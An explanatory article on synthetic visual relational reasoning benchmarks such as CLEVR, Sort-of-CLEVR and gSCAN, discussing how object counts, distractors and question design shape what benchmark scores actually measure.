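# Distractors and Object Counts in Synthetic Benchmarks of Visual Relational Reasoning

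## Synthetic scenes and what a benchmark score measures

A synthetic benchmark of visual relational reasoning tests computer vision systems on computer-generated pictures. The pictures show simple objects, typically coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders on a bare surface. The questions are about how the objects relate to each other, such as which is left of which, what lies behind the cylinder, or whether two of them are the same size. Researchers use these tests to find out whether a system can work with relations or only recognises objects and guesses well. How much they can learn from a score depends on how many objects the program puts in each picture and which ones.

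Most such tests use visual question answering, in which a system receives an image and a question about it and has to return the right answer, with both question and answer in ordinary language. Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, date the task's first dataset to 2014. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, followed with about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions, and noted that a computer can mark many of the answers because they are only a few words long.

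Benchmark scores are hard to interpret when the questions are about photographs. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) observe in *CLEVR* that people often ask "What covers the ground?" about pictures with snow on the ground, so a system that has learnt to answer "snow" can do well without understanding the scene. Wrong answers are also ambiguous, because the system may have missed an object, reasoned badly or lacked some piece of everyday knowledge. Lin (2026) raises a similar objection in *StateSight*, noting that broad benchmarks often mix perception, text reading, domain knowledge, habits of language and reasoning in one evaluation.

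A generated scene removes much of this. The program records every object it places, so it can compute the right answer exactly, without human labeling. General knowledge doesn't help, because nothing about the world makes a small rubber cube in such a picture more likely to be blue than red. A designer can also change one thing, such as the number of objects, while holding the rest fixed, which is very hard to do with photographs.

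The drawback of synthetic scenes is that they differ from real ones. Johnson and colleagues warned from the start that a system hand-built around CLEVR's rules might do well on CLEVR but fail in real settings. *CVT-Bench* (Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026) asked five recent models spatial questions about CLEVR-style scenes and real rooms, using the same protocol for both. The average F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missed relations, was 82.1% on the synthetic scenes and 73.7% on the real ones.

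### How CLEVR makes an item

CLEVR (Compositional Language and Elementary Visual Reasoning) has 100,000 images and nearly a million questions. Researchers still use its image generator, which produced the synthetic half of CVT-Bench. CLEVR has only 96 possible kinds of object, which combine three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours. It has only four spatial relations: left, right, in front and behind.

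Each item starts as a scene graph, a machine-readable list of a scene's objects, their attributes and their relations. Sarkar, Yu and Idris (2025), in *Reasoning in Computer Vision*, write it as a directed graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of objects, R is the set of relation types, and E ⊆ V × R × V is the set of labelled relations. For example, E might contain (cube, behind, cylinder). CLEVR's generator samples such a graph at random and renders it with the 3D program Blender. In CLEVR's deliberately simple definition, one object is "behind" another if it lies further along the camera's viewing direction, projected onto the ground. In everyday English the word also depends on context, which Johnson and colleagues found too difficult to reproduce.

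Every scene has between three and ten objects. *CLEVR Image Generation*, the documentation for the code, explains that the generator picks the number at random and adds the objects one by one, each at a random position. It accepts a position only if the new object's centre is far enough from every other centre, which keeps objects from intersecting. It also requires a minimum margin between each pair, both from left to right and from front to back, to exclude pairs so closely aligned that a relation such as "left of" would be ambiguous. If it cannot place an object after a set number of tries, it deletes all the objects and starts over.

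The generator then checks that every object is visible. It draws a version of the scene without lighting or shading, gives each object its own flat colour and counts the pixels of each colour. Every object must show at least 100 pixels, about an eighth of one per cent of a 320 by 240 picture, so an object can pass with most of its surface hidden behind a neighbour. The distance and margin rules become harder to meet as a scene fills up, because each new object is checked against all those already placed, from two for the third object to nine for the tenth.

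The question comes from a template and has a functional program, a short chain of elementary operations that a computer can run on the scene graph. CLEVR has 90 question families with about four wordings each, and its generator discards questions that would be ambiguous or trivial for a particular scene.

Johnson and colleagues work through an example with three objects: a small brown cube, a grey cylinder behind it, and a large brown cube at the back. The question is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" Its program has seven operations.

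| Operation | What it returns in this scene |
|---|---|
| scene | all three objects |
| filter_shape (cylinder) | a set that contains only the cylinder |
| unique | the cylinder, as a single object |
| relate (behind) | a set that contains only the large cube |
| filter_shape (cube) | the same set, since it holds nothing but a cube |
| unique | the large cube, as a single object |
| query_color | brown |

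The large cube is the target, the object the question asks about. The cylinder is the anchor, the object the question uses to pick out the target. The *unique* operation also checks for ill-posed questions, and would have stopped and flagged this one if the scene had contained two cylinders. The program doesn't use the picture at any step, whereas a system being tested is given only the picture and the question.

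### Recognition, binding and relational reasoning

To get from pixels to "brown", a system has to work out information that the program reads from the scene graph. The first step is recognition, which means finding the objects in the image and identifying their attributes. Here the objects are two cubes and a cylinder, and the colours are brown and grey. Binding means keeping each object's colour, shape and position together. A system could correctly detect two cubes, a cylinder and both colours, but still wrongly assign grey to the cube at the back. Relational reasoning means deriving the answer from the relations between two or more objects, in this case by going from the cylinder to the object behind it.

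The boundary between recognition and reasoning is partly a matter of convention. Sarkar and colleagues treat detection and recognition as an input layer that comes before any reasoning. Ke, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Explain Before You Answer*, draw a similar line between perception and logical reasoning but count extracting relations from the image as perception. On that view, seeing that the cube is behind the cylinder would be perception, and reasoning would begin only when that relation is used.

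Changing the small cube's colour to red helps distinguish the three errors. The right answer is still "brown", but "red" now suggests that the system ignored the relation or reversed it, "grey" that it gave the cube the cylinder's colour, and "purple" that it misread a colour. These are only suggestions, because a system that applied "behind" correctly but swapped the colours of the two cubes would also answer "red".

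In *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017) built a simplified dataset of pictures, each containing six flat shapes in different colours. Some questions were about a single object, such as the shape of the grey one. Others required comparing objects, such as the shape of the object farthest from the grey one. An ordinary neural network answered over 94% of the single-object questions correctly but only 63% of the relational ones. Both kinds of question used the same pictures, so difficulty recognising the shapes is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

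Binding failures are harder to isolate. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) introduces BedBench, a benchmark that includes a task testing something close to binding. The task shows an object made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks and asks how many blocks there are of each colour, so a model must match each colour to its count. People answered correctly 93.3% of the time and the best model 7.2%. But the task also involves counting and partly hidden blocks. Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 3.0% to 52.4% when the same blocks were laid out as flat tiles, so mismatched colours and counts explain at most part of the failures.

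### Two ways a score can mislead

Diagnostic validity is how well a score reflects the ability the test was designed to measure. Psychologists call it construct validity and have worried about it for much longer than computer scientists have, because nobody can check something like personality directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review by Bean and colleagues, applies the idea to language models. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), the review found that of 445 benchmarks, more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or none at all, and a little under half reported no validation.

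Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), describes two major threats to validity. The first is construct-irrelevant variance, which means that scores vary with something other than the ability being tested. His example is a test of subject knowledge that requires so much reading skill that poor readers do badly on it. The second is construct underrepresentation, which means that the test is too narrow and leaves out something important. For a benchmark of relational reasoning, the extreme case would be a set of questions that a system can answer without using any relation.

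The number of objects affects both. In a crowded scene, a system that understands "behind" perfectly may still answer wrongly because it mistook a half-hidden cylinder for a cube. Its score then varies with recognition, which the test was not supposed to measure. With few objects, the relation may no longer affect the answer. If both cubes are brown, as in the original example, a system can ignore "behind the cylinder", report the colour of either cube and get full marks.

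Crowded scenes pose one of Messick's two threats to validity, construct-irrelevant variance, but scenes that are too sparse may pose both. Messick splits this variance into irrelevant difficulty, which makes scores too low, and irrelevant easiness, which makes scores too high because extraneous clues let people answer correctly without the ability. Clutter is a plain case of irrelevant difficulty. A scene that is too sparse leaves the relation untested, which is construct underrepresentation, and it may also reward a system for following some other clue, which is irrelevant easiness. Messick adds that both threats are present in every assessment, so a designer who tunes the number of objects should expect to reduce them at best.

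People can also disagree about what counts as irrelevant, a matter Messick calls "tricky and contentious". If the claim is that a model understands spatial relations, difficulty in picking out objects contaminates the score. But clutter is fair if the claim is that the model can reason about relations in crowded scenes, because picking out objects is then part of the ability. The same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for the other, which fits Messick's view that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test itself.

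It is easy to find tests that do not require the ability they are meant to measure. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that on 500 questions about parts and wholes, where guessing would give 33.3%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 93.2% with the real image and 94.4% with a plain grey image in its place. With a different prompt wording, it scored 90.6% with the real image and 86.8% with the grey one. These questions therefore hardly measure vision. Using generated images does not by itself prevent this problem. On a multiple-choice version of a BedBench task whose answer options had a fixed layout, one model scored 100% by choosing the third option every time.

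To guard against irrelevant difficulty, Vellamcheti and colleagues excluded objects from their questions if nobody could reliably identify them. They also found that the models correctly identified the tagged objects in the synthetic scenes, so wrong answers about relations are less likely to result from misidentified objects.

### CLEVR's first results

Johnson and colleagues tried six methods on CLEVR in 2016. The scores are history now, but they show what a diagnostic test can reveal and how easily people can over-read it. Santoro and colleagues set most of them beside their own results of 2017. In percentages:

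| System | All questions | Naming an attribute | Comparing attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 92.6 | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| Most common answer for the question type | 41.8 | 36.0 | 51.3 |
| Question only, no image | 46.8 | 36.8 | 51.8 |
| Image and question | 52.3 | 49.3 | 53.0 |
| Image and question, with spatial attention | 68.5 | 85.3 | 52.3 |
| The same design, retrained in 2017 | 76.6 | 82.6 | 75.4 |
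| Relation Network, 2017 | 95.5 | 97.9 | 97.1 |

The best system of 2016 used spatial attention, a mechanism that gives more weight to some regions of an image than to others. It could name an object's colour or shape quite well, but it performed at about chance when judging whether two objects had the same colour or shape. Johnson and colleagues suggested that its attention could not focus on two objects at once. Santoro and colleagues then retrained the same design with better settings and trained its image-processing layers on CLEVR too, and accuracy on comparison questions rose to 75.4%. So a good part of the earlier failure at comparison came from how the system had been trained.

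A system that never saw the picture and always gave the most common answer was right on about 35% of counting questions, where answers run from zero to ten. The range of three to ten objects per scene is part of the reason. The questions count subsets of those objects, and Johnson and colleagues could not spread the answers evenly.

The Relation Network that overtook human accuracy in 2017 has a simple core. It applies one small network g to every pair of objects, adds up the results and passes the sum to a second network f:

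RN(O) = f( Σ g(oᵢ, oⱼ) ), summed over all pairs i, j.

A version that received a list of the objects and their attributes instead of pixels scored 96.4%, less than a percentage point higher than the pixel version. The two versions differed in size, so the comparison is rough, but having to identify objects from pixels does not seem to have lowered this system's accuracy much.

A model can score well on CLEVR and still do much worse when colours and shapes are paired differently than in training. In one of the 2016 experiments, Johnson and colleagues gave cubes one set of four colours and cylinders another during training, then swapped the sets for the test. The attention system's accuracy on the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%, apparently because it had learnt which colours go with which shapes. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) notes that accuracy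 also dropped substantially on this version for many later models with almost perfect scores on ordinary CLEVR.

The best systems now answer most plain questions about relative position correctly. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90 to 97% on them, while earlier models scored 71 to 73%. Vellamcheti and colleagues set a harder task with their CLEVR-style scenes, in which the model sees a scene from one side and must say where the objects would be relative to each other when seen from another. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F1 of 94.2% when given one scene at a time.

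## Which objects in a scene count as distractors

For the question "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", the large cube at the back is the target and the cylinder is the anchor. A distractor is any other object in the scene, such as the small cube at the front.

A competing distractor is one that a system would choose if it ignored one condition in the question. The target here must be a cube and must be behind the cylinder. The small cube competes because it meets the shape condition, and a sphere behind the cylinder would compete because it meets the position condition. An inert distractor is one that a system would not choose, whichever condition it ignored. A sphere in front of the cylinder is inert because it meets neither condition.

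These roles depend on the question and the scene together. Suppose that the small cube is red, the cylinder is large, and there is also a small green sphere at the very front. Two questions about this scene give every object a different role:

| Object, from front to back | "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" | "What shape is the small thing in front of the red cube?" |
|---|---|---|
| small green sphere | inert distractor | target |
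| small red cube | competing distractor | anchor |
| large grey cylinder | anchor | inert distractor |
| large brown cube | target | competing distractor |

In the question about the red cube, the brown cube is a distractor for the anchor, because a system that overlooks "red" might start from the brown cube instead. Changing the scene can also change which objects are distractors. If the sphere moves to the back, it becomes a distractor in the question about the cylinder, although it is still small, green and round.

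Some distractors fall between competing and inert. The target "the large metal cube behind the cylinder" has to meet four conditions. A competing distractor fails exactly one of them, and an inert distractor fails all four. A small rubber cube behind the cylinder fails two, so only a system that ignored both size and material would choose it. When the target has to meet just one condition, every distractor competes, because a system that ignored that condition could choose any object in the scene.

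*Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) tests vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, with a competitor of this kind. In one version, the relation is having an equal number of objects. The correct choice shows three green circles, in a colour and shape that neither sample picture uses. The competitor shows five red squares, the same objects as in one of the samples but the wrong number of them. A model that picks it has probably matched the objects and ignored the relation. In each of three open-source families, the larger model chose the correct picture more often than the smaller one, by 46, 30 and 73 percentage points.

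### Distractors that a system cannot ignore

An object is relevant if a system must know its attributes or position to answer the question by its intended steps. Distractors are often irrelevant in this sense. If the question about the cylinder is well posed, a system can find the cylinder, find a cube behind it and stop. But distractors are relevant to other questions.

Distractors can be relevant to a question. For example, in a scene with six objects, the question "Which object is farthest from the grey one?" has one anchor, one target and four distractors. All six objects are relevant, because finding the farthest one requires knowing where the others are.

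Counting questions similarly make every possible match relevant, including objects that turn out not to match. "How many cubes are behind the cylinder?" can have several targets or none, and missing or misreading one possible match can change the total.

For a question about existence, the number of relevant objects depends on the answer. A system can justify answering "yes" to "Is there a red cube?" as soon as it finds one, but to justify "no" it must rule out every object in the scene.

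Questions about shared attributes can also require a system to search the whole scene. CLEVR has an operation that returns all the other objects that share an attribute, such as colour, with the anchor. To find "the object that is the same colour as the cylinder", a system may have to compare the cylinder with every other object, because the question does not specify a location. Johnson and colleagues found that their best system correctly answered 93% of questions about an object's attributes when they used one spatial relation, but only 78% when they used one shared attribute. They suggest that the system had trouble keeping the anchor's attribute in memory. Having more candidates to check may also have contributed, but the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

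Relevance is hard to turn into a rule that a computer can apply. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, needed such a rule to check heatmaps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer. They concluded that complex questions have no unique set of relevant objects, and used three rules, each broader than the last. In their example, the program filters the scene for shiny objects, then for spheres, which leaves one small brown sphere. It then collects the other objects of the same size.

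- The strictest rule marks only objects that the program has to identify uniquely, which here means the sphere.
- A broader rule also marks the last set of objects in the program that is not empty, which adds the three other small objects.
- The broadest rule marks everything that any step returned after the initial list of the whole scene. This adds a large purple cylinder, because it is shiny.

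The same question therefore has one, four or five relevant objects, depending on the rule.

*CLEVR-X* (Salewski, Koepke and colleagues, 2022) traces the programs in a similar way to generate written explanations of the answers. For a count, it records every match. If nothing matches, the explanation states only that the scene has no such object. That suits an explanation, which should be short, but it would be a poor measure of how much a system has to look at, because a correct "no" depends on all the objects that the program rejected.

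### Sort-of-CLEVR

Sort-of-CLEVR, the simplified dataset that Santoro and colleagues built in 2017, shows how much of this a designer can control. It has 10,000 small pictures, each with six objects. Each object is randomly a square or a circle, and the six objects in a picture all have different colours: red, blue, green, orange, yellow and grey.

Each picture has ten non-relational and ten relational questions, and every question identifies an object by its colour. The non-relational questions ask for the object's shape, whether it is in the left or right half of the picture, or whether it is in the top or bottom half. The relational questions ask for the shape of the object closest to it or farthest from it, or how many objects share its shape. Each question is a string of eleven bits, six for the colour and five for the type of question, to keep language out of the test.

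Every picture contains exactly one object in each of the six colours, so a system never has to combine two attributes, such as "small" and "red", to find the anchor. It also never has to check whether the anchor exists.

Unique colours do not help a system find the target of a relational question. A question about the object farthest from the grey one identifies its target only by distance, so all four distractors are candidates. There are only two shapes, so a system that picks the wrong object will still give the right shape about half the time.

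Both kinds of question use the same pictures but differ in how many objects are relevant. "What is the shape of the gray object?" has one relevant object, while the question about the farthest object has six. A model could therefore score lower on relational questions partly because it has to locate more objects correctly.

Santoro and colleagues compared a Relation Network with a plain network. Both began with a convolutional network, which scans the picture with small filters to pick up local patterns. The plain network then passed the result to ordinary layers that process the whole picture at once, while the Relation Network compared parts of the picture in pairs. The Relation Network scored above 94% on both relational and non-relational questions, while the plain network scored only 63% on the relational ones.

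The plain network's average combines very different scores on different types of question. It scored 52.3% on questions about the closest and farthest objects, hardly better than guessing between two shapes. If each of the three relational types made up a third of the questions, it must have scored about 84% on counting, where always giving the most likely number would be right about 31% of the time. It seems to have learnt to count shapes but not to compare distances. The Relation Network's high score makes it unlikely that six objects were too many to recognise.

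Santoro and colleagues had not released their pictures, so Cao, Liang and colleagues (2018) generated a new set from the published description for *Visual Question Reasoning on General Dependency Tree*. The relational questions in the new set were all about the closest or farthest object, the type of question on which the plain network had failed. Their network, which follows the question's grammatical structure, correctly answered 99.85% of the non-relational questions and 96.20% of the relational ones.

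### Why a Relation Network works on pairs

A Relation Network applies a small network, g, to every pair of objects and adds up the outputs. In the version for answering questions, g also receives the question, because which relations matter depends on the question.

A Relation Network learns one comparison and reuses it for every pair of inputs, whereas ordinary layers would have to learn it separately for each pair. What the network learns from a red square and a blue circle can therefore carry over to any other pair. Because the network adds up the outputs, the order of the objects makes no difference.

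When the input is a picture, g compares cells of a coarse grid rather than the objects in the scene. The convolutional layers reduce the picture to this grid, and the network treats each cell, tagged with its position, as an object. A cell may cover a whole cube, part of one or only background. For CLEVR, four layers that each halve the width turn a picture 128 pixels wide into a grid of 8 by 8 cells. These 64 cells form 64² = 4,096 pairs, counting each cell's pair with itself, whether the scene holds three objects or ten. The network pairs the actual objects only when it receives a description of the scene instead of pixels.

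### How the number of pairs grows

A scene with n objects has n(n − 1) ordered pairs, because each object can be related to n − 1 others. Order matters for a relation such as "left of", because "the cube is left of the sphere" means something different from "the sphere is left of the cube".

| Objects in the scene | Pairs that link one given anchor to another object | All ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
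| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |

Adding an object to a scene of n objects creates 2n new ordered pairs. CLEVR's largest scenes have a little more than three times as many objects as its smallest, and fifteen times as many ordered pairs.

A system can answer most questions by checking only a few of these pairs. In a scene of ten objects, finding the cube behind the cylinder requires checking at most the nine pairs that link the cylinder to another object. Answering "Are any two objects the same colour?" may require comparing every object with every other, but that takes only 45 comparisons because order doesn't affect whether colours match.

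The total number of objects is therefore an ambiguous measure of difficulty. Each added object is one more thing for a system to find and identify, and it may hide or resemble another object. It also adds possible relations, though the question determines how many of them matter. If accuracy is lower on scenes of ten objects than on scenes of three, the object count alone doesn't show whether the cause is clutter or the number of relevant relations.

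### Relational complexity

Psychologists faced a similar problem in measuring how hard a task is for people. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, proposed counting the variables a person must relate at the same time. A task's relational complexity is this count at its most complex step, when the person uses the least demanding strategy available to people. "Bigger than" relates two things, so it is binary. A love triangle relates three people, so it is ternary. A proportion such as a/b = c/d is quaternary, because whether it holds depends on all four numbers.

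The measure ignores the number of steps. Halford and colleagues give the example of counting peas in a box, which takes many steps but puts little mental load on a person at any one time. By the same reasoning, "the cube behind the cylinder" is a binary relation whether the scene has three objects or ten. Finding which of six objects is farthest from an anchor involves all six, but a person can go through them in turn and remember the farthest so far. Each step involves comparing two distances from the anchor, and so at most three objects.

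A relation that seems to link three things may also break down into simpler ones. In an example from Halford and colleagues, John played tennis at the school and soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. The game alone determines the place, so two binary relations, one between person and game and one between game and place, preserve all the information. If Mark also played soccer at the school, the relation would be truly ternary, because splitting it this way would wrongly suggest that John might have played soccer there too.

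Halford and colleagues estimated from a range of experiments that adults can relate about four variables at once. They also asked 30 academics and graduate students for the most complex statistical interaction they could interpret with confidence. The most common answer, given by 14 of them, was an interaction between three factors, or four variables counting the outcome. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* puts the limit at two variables for most two-year-olds and three for most five-year-olds.

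Halford and colleagues exclude vision from this limit because they consider it a specialised process with a higher capacity. In people, then, clutter and relational load should draw largely on different resources. This separation is not guaranteed in a neural network trained to map pixels to answers.

Relational complexity is only part of what makes a question hard. In CLEVR, Johnson and colleagues' best system scored 92% on attribute questions that chained two spatial relations, but 74% on those that joined two relations with "and". Both kinds break down into binary steps, but the joined kind also requires holding one result in memory while working out another, which Halford and colleagues treat separately from relational complexity.

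Some evidence from current language models suggests that relational complexity predicts difficulty better than the number of objects. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on text problems, which involve no visual clutter. One task was to decide whether all the molecules in a list had the same chemical formula. A model can do this by checking one molecule at a time against the shared formula, so the relation it has to check is binary however long the list is. Average accuracy rose from 56% with five molecules to 71% with fifty.

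In another task, models had to identify species that had independently evolved the same genetic pattern. Accuracy fell from 35% with four such species to 1% with twenty-five. *REL* sets relational complexity equal to the number of species. This is questionable, because Halford and colleagues would first ask whether a solver could check the species a few at a time. Models also scored only if they named every species correctly, which by itself makes longer lists harder.

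*REL* distinguishes relational complexity from "operand complexity", the difficulty of identifying the things a relation links. Comparing molecular formulas and finding the largest structure that a set of molecules shares are both binary tasks, but the second takes more work per comparison, and its average score was 38.1%, compared with 65.7% for the first. In a picture, partly hiding a cylinder would also raise operand complexity without changing the complexity of the relation "behind".

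Researchers can separate relational load from clutter by varying the relation while keeping the number of objects fixed. *The Role of Perceptual Interference, Semantic Interference, and Relational Integration*, a study of how children reason by analogy, found that they did worse on quaternary relations than on binary ones. But the two conditions had different numbers of objects, so the study could not rule out visual noise as a cause. It recommends replacing an object that takes part in the relation with one that does not, which would lower the relational load without changing the number of objects.

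A later version of Sort-of-CLEVR still has six objects in every picture, and *Compositional Attention* (2021) describes its questions as unary, binary or ternary. *Attention-based Iterative Decomposition for Tensor Product Representation* (2024) describes the binary and ternary types as relations among two and three objects, and illustrates them with a question about the object farthest from the blue one. A system has to locate all six objects to answer that question, so the labels do not give the number of relevant objects.

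## How a relational question can be answered without the relation

A question can mention a relation that makes no difference to its answer. In a scene with only one cube, "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" has the same answer as "What color is the cube?", so a system that cannot tell left from right can still answer correctly. How often this happens depends largely on which objects the generator puts in the scene.

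### Ill-posed and degenerate questions

Johnson and colleagues call the question about the lone cube degenerate, because it doesn't need to mention the sphere. If several cubes are to the right of the sphere, the question is instead ill-posed, because "the cube" could mean any of them.

Both faults depend on how many cubes there are and where they are. Suppose the scene has one sphere. The question is well posed if exactly one cube is to the right of the sphere, and it avoids being degenerate if at least one other cube is not. So a system needs the relation to pick out the target only if the scene contains such a cube, which acts as a competing distractor.

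Templates can be filled in too many ways for the simplest method of avoiding bad questions, which is to fill them in at random and throw out the failures. CLEVR can state or leave out an object's size, colour, material and shape, which allows 3 × 9 × 3 × 4 = 324 descriptions of a single object. Its templates have up to 19 blanks, enough for four objects linked by three relations, which allow about 700 billion combinations. Most of these describe something the scene does not contain.

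CLEVR's generator uses a depth-first search instead. It fills in one blank at a time, checks each choice against the scene graph, and follows one partly completed question as far as it can before trying another. When a choice can lead only to ill-posed or degenerate questions, the generator backs up and tries a different value. For example, if it tries "sphere" as the anchor and the scene has no sphere, it can rule out every question about something to the left of, to the right of, behind or in front of a sphere without filling in the other blanks.

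### The effective question

A question can pass this check and still have an answer that doesn't depend on the relation. The question about the cube behind the grey cylinder was an example, because the small cube at the front and the large cube at the back were both brown.

To measure this, Johnson and colleagues find the effective question, the shortest pruned version of a question's program that gives the same answer for that scene. They work outwards from the innermost operation, at each step replacing an operation's usual input with the whole scene, which cuts out everything before it.

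Pruned questions are often ill-posed, so Johnson and colleagues also loosen the rules. The *unique* operation now passes on whatever set it receives, *relate* returns every object that stands in the relation to any member of the set, and *query_color* returns all the colours it finds. For "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", the pruning goes like this:

| Operation cut at this step | What the program now looks for | Objects it finds | Colours it returns |
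|---|---|---|---|
| none | the cube behind the cylinder | large cube | brown |
| filter_shape (cylinder) | a cube behind anything | large cube | brown |
| the first unique | a cube behind anything | large cube | brown |
| relate (behind) | any cube | both cubes | brown |
| filter_shape (cube) | any object | all three objects | brown and grey |

The last cut changes the result, so the effective question is "What color is the cube?" It has four operations, compared with seven in the original.

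If the small cube were red, a system would need the relation to answer the question, but not the cylinder. The large cube is the only cube behind anything, so the system could look for a cube behind any object and still answer "brown". Adding a small green sphere at the very front would put the red cube behind something too, and then only the full program would return "brown" alone. The sphere is an inert distractor, but it makes the anchor necessary by this measure.

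The measure misses some shortcuts. In the scene with the green sphere, a system could still answer "brown" by choosing whichever cube is farther back, a shortcut that no pruned version of the program uses.

Johnson and colleagues compared accuracy with a question's size, the number of operations in its program. On questions about an object's attributes, accuracy appeared unrelated to full size, but every system made more errors as effective size grew. They analysed questions about shared attributes separately, because those have at most 10 operations while the others have up to 20. On the shared-attribute questions, accuracy stayed level or rose with full size, and again fell with effective size.

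A good score on long questions therefore doesn't show that a system can follow long chains of reasoning, because many long questions have a small effective size. Accuracy falls as effective size grows, but this may be partly due to clutter. In a scene with more objects, each step of a question has more objects to rule out, so questions with a large effective size probably come from more crowded scenes on average.

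### Absolute position in place of relative position

A system can also use an object's position in the picture instead of its relation to another object. One of Johnson and colleagues' example questions is about the material of a purple cube in front of a yellow metal sphere. Only one purple cube is in the front half of the scene, so a system can find it there and ignore the sphere.

Johnson and colleagues detected such questions automatically by changing the *relate* operation to ignore the anchor and return every object in the matching half of the image, such as the right half for "right of". If the program still gives the same answer, the question requires only absolute position.

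This shortcut works best when few objects compete with the target. Suppose that a generator scatters objects evenly and independently from left to right, and that exactly one cube is to the right of the only sphere. If there is one competing cube, "the cube in the right half" picks out the target unless all three objects fall in the same half, so it works 75% of the time. With k competing cubes, the probability is

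m(m + 1) / 2^(m + 1), where m = k + 2.

It falls to 47% with three competing cubes and 22% with five. These figures are only approximate for CLEVR, whose generator keeps objects apart.

When Johnson and colleagues excluded questions that absolute position could answer, their best system, which used spatial attention, did significantly worse on attribute questions. On the remaining counting questions, no system beat one given only the question. On the remaining existence questions, none beat always giving the most common answer. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the systems had relied on absolute position and had not learnt what spatial relations mean. The attention system's 93% accuracy on attribute questions with one spatial relation therefore probably overstates how well it handled the relation.

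Some newer models may use the same shortcut when they make mistakes. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on questions about photographs, then swapped the target and anchor in each question. The swap should turn "left" into "right" and "above" into "below", but the answer stayed the same for 64–93% of the questions the models had got wrong.

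A model would behave this way if it looked only at the target's position and both objects were in the same half of the picture, if it couldn't locate the objects, or if it mixed up their roles. The swap does not distinguish between these explanations. A fixed preference also explains some of the errors. In 93% of the left-right questions that Qwen2.5-VL-3B got wrong, its answer matched the one it gave when shown a blank picture.

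Questions about depth allow a related shortcut, because objects higher in a picture tend to be farther away. On one set of depth questions, Cui and colleagues found that this rule gave the right answer 84.9% of the time, and that Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed it equally often. The model answered only some of the exceptions correctly. In CLEVR, all the objects stand on the same flat surface and the camera looks down on them, so exceptions should be rare, even with distractors added to the surface.

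### How the number of objects gives answers away

CLEVR's generator is designed to make the possible answers equally common within each question family. This largely works for existence questions, such as "Are there any cubes to the right of the red thing?", where always giving the most common answer scores 50%. But a system that read only the question scored 60%.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that longer descriptions make "no" more likely. A scene is less likely to contain a large red cube than a red cube, and a question family can include both descriptions. The number of objects matters as well. If every object has random attributes, the chance that a scene contains at least one match is:

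| Objects in the scene | Any red object | A large red cube |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 6% |
| 10 | 74% | 19% |

A system could therefore use the number of objects as a clue, answering "yes" more often when the picture is crowded. Balancing the answers within each family doesn't remove this clue, because a family covers both sparse and crowded scenes. A question-only baseline can't reveal it either, since the clue is in the picture.

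Counting questions have a similar weakness. A system given only the question scored 42% on them. The attention system was also given the picture but scored only 52%, so most of its score could be achieved without the picture.

Other questions compare the sizes of two groups, such as whether there are fewer cubes than red things. Here too, a longer description may go with a smaller group, which could explain why the question-only system did better than chance. A system that saw the picture but ignored word order did no better than chance, because it couldn't match the words to the group they described.

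### How much of a command gSCAN really tests

The number of distractors can also depend on how the question is worded. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN, in which a model must carry out commands such as "walk to the red square cautiously". The model receives a list of each grid cell's contents instead of a picture, so visual recognition plays no part. The objects are circles, squares and cylinders in four colours and four sizes. The generator ensures that each command has only one possible target. If the command mentions size, the generator adds a competing object, such as a larger square when the target is "the small square".

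Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *ReaSCAN*, examined how gSCAN chooses the other distractors. gSCAN's generator lists every kind of object that doesn't fit the description and uses half of them. For "the circle", the other kinds are squares and cylinders, so there is only one distractor and a random choice finds the target half the time. For "the blue circle", there are eleven other combinations of colour and shape, so there are five or six distractors and a random choice finds the target only about one time in six or seven. If a model does worse on longer commands, it may have more trouble with the language or make fewer lucky guesses.

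Most of these distractors also do little to test understanding. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the target is a red circle and the only distractor that matters is another red circle of a different size. Moving the other objects or changing their shapes and colours wouldn't affect the correct actions unless this created a second possible target.

Wu and colleagues also audited two of gSCAN's test sets, which are meant to show whether a model can combine a familiar colour with a familiar shape. The first uses the phrase "yellow square", which never appears in training. A model needed both words to find the target in only 62.7% of the items. Colour alone was enough in 25.2%, shape alone in 10.6%, and either one in 1.4%. The targets in the second are red squares, which are never targets in training. A model needed both colour and shape in 62.5% of its items.

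In more than a third of the items, a model could find the target without combining colour and shape, but models may not have done so. Ruis and colleagues' standard network scored 23.5% on the red squares, less than the 37.5% of items in which one of the two words was enough. A second method, which created extra training examples by recombining parts of existing ones, scored 78.8%. It must have succeeded on many items that required both words, though lucky guesses may have helped.

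Ordinary gSCAN commands also describe only one object, so word order doesn't matter. A model can follow "walk to the red square cautiously" even with the words shuffled. In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) found that a general-purpose Transformer did well on most of the benchmark's test sets and outperformed more specialised methods. They proposed new tasks involving relations between objects. Wu and colleagues built ReaSCAN for a similar reason, with distractors meant to make every part of a command necessary.

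### Keeping the objects and changing the arrangement

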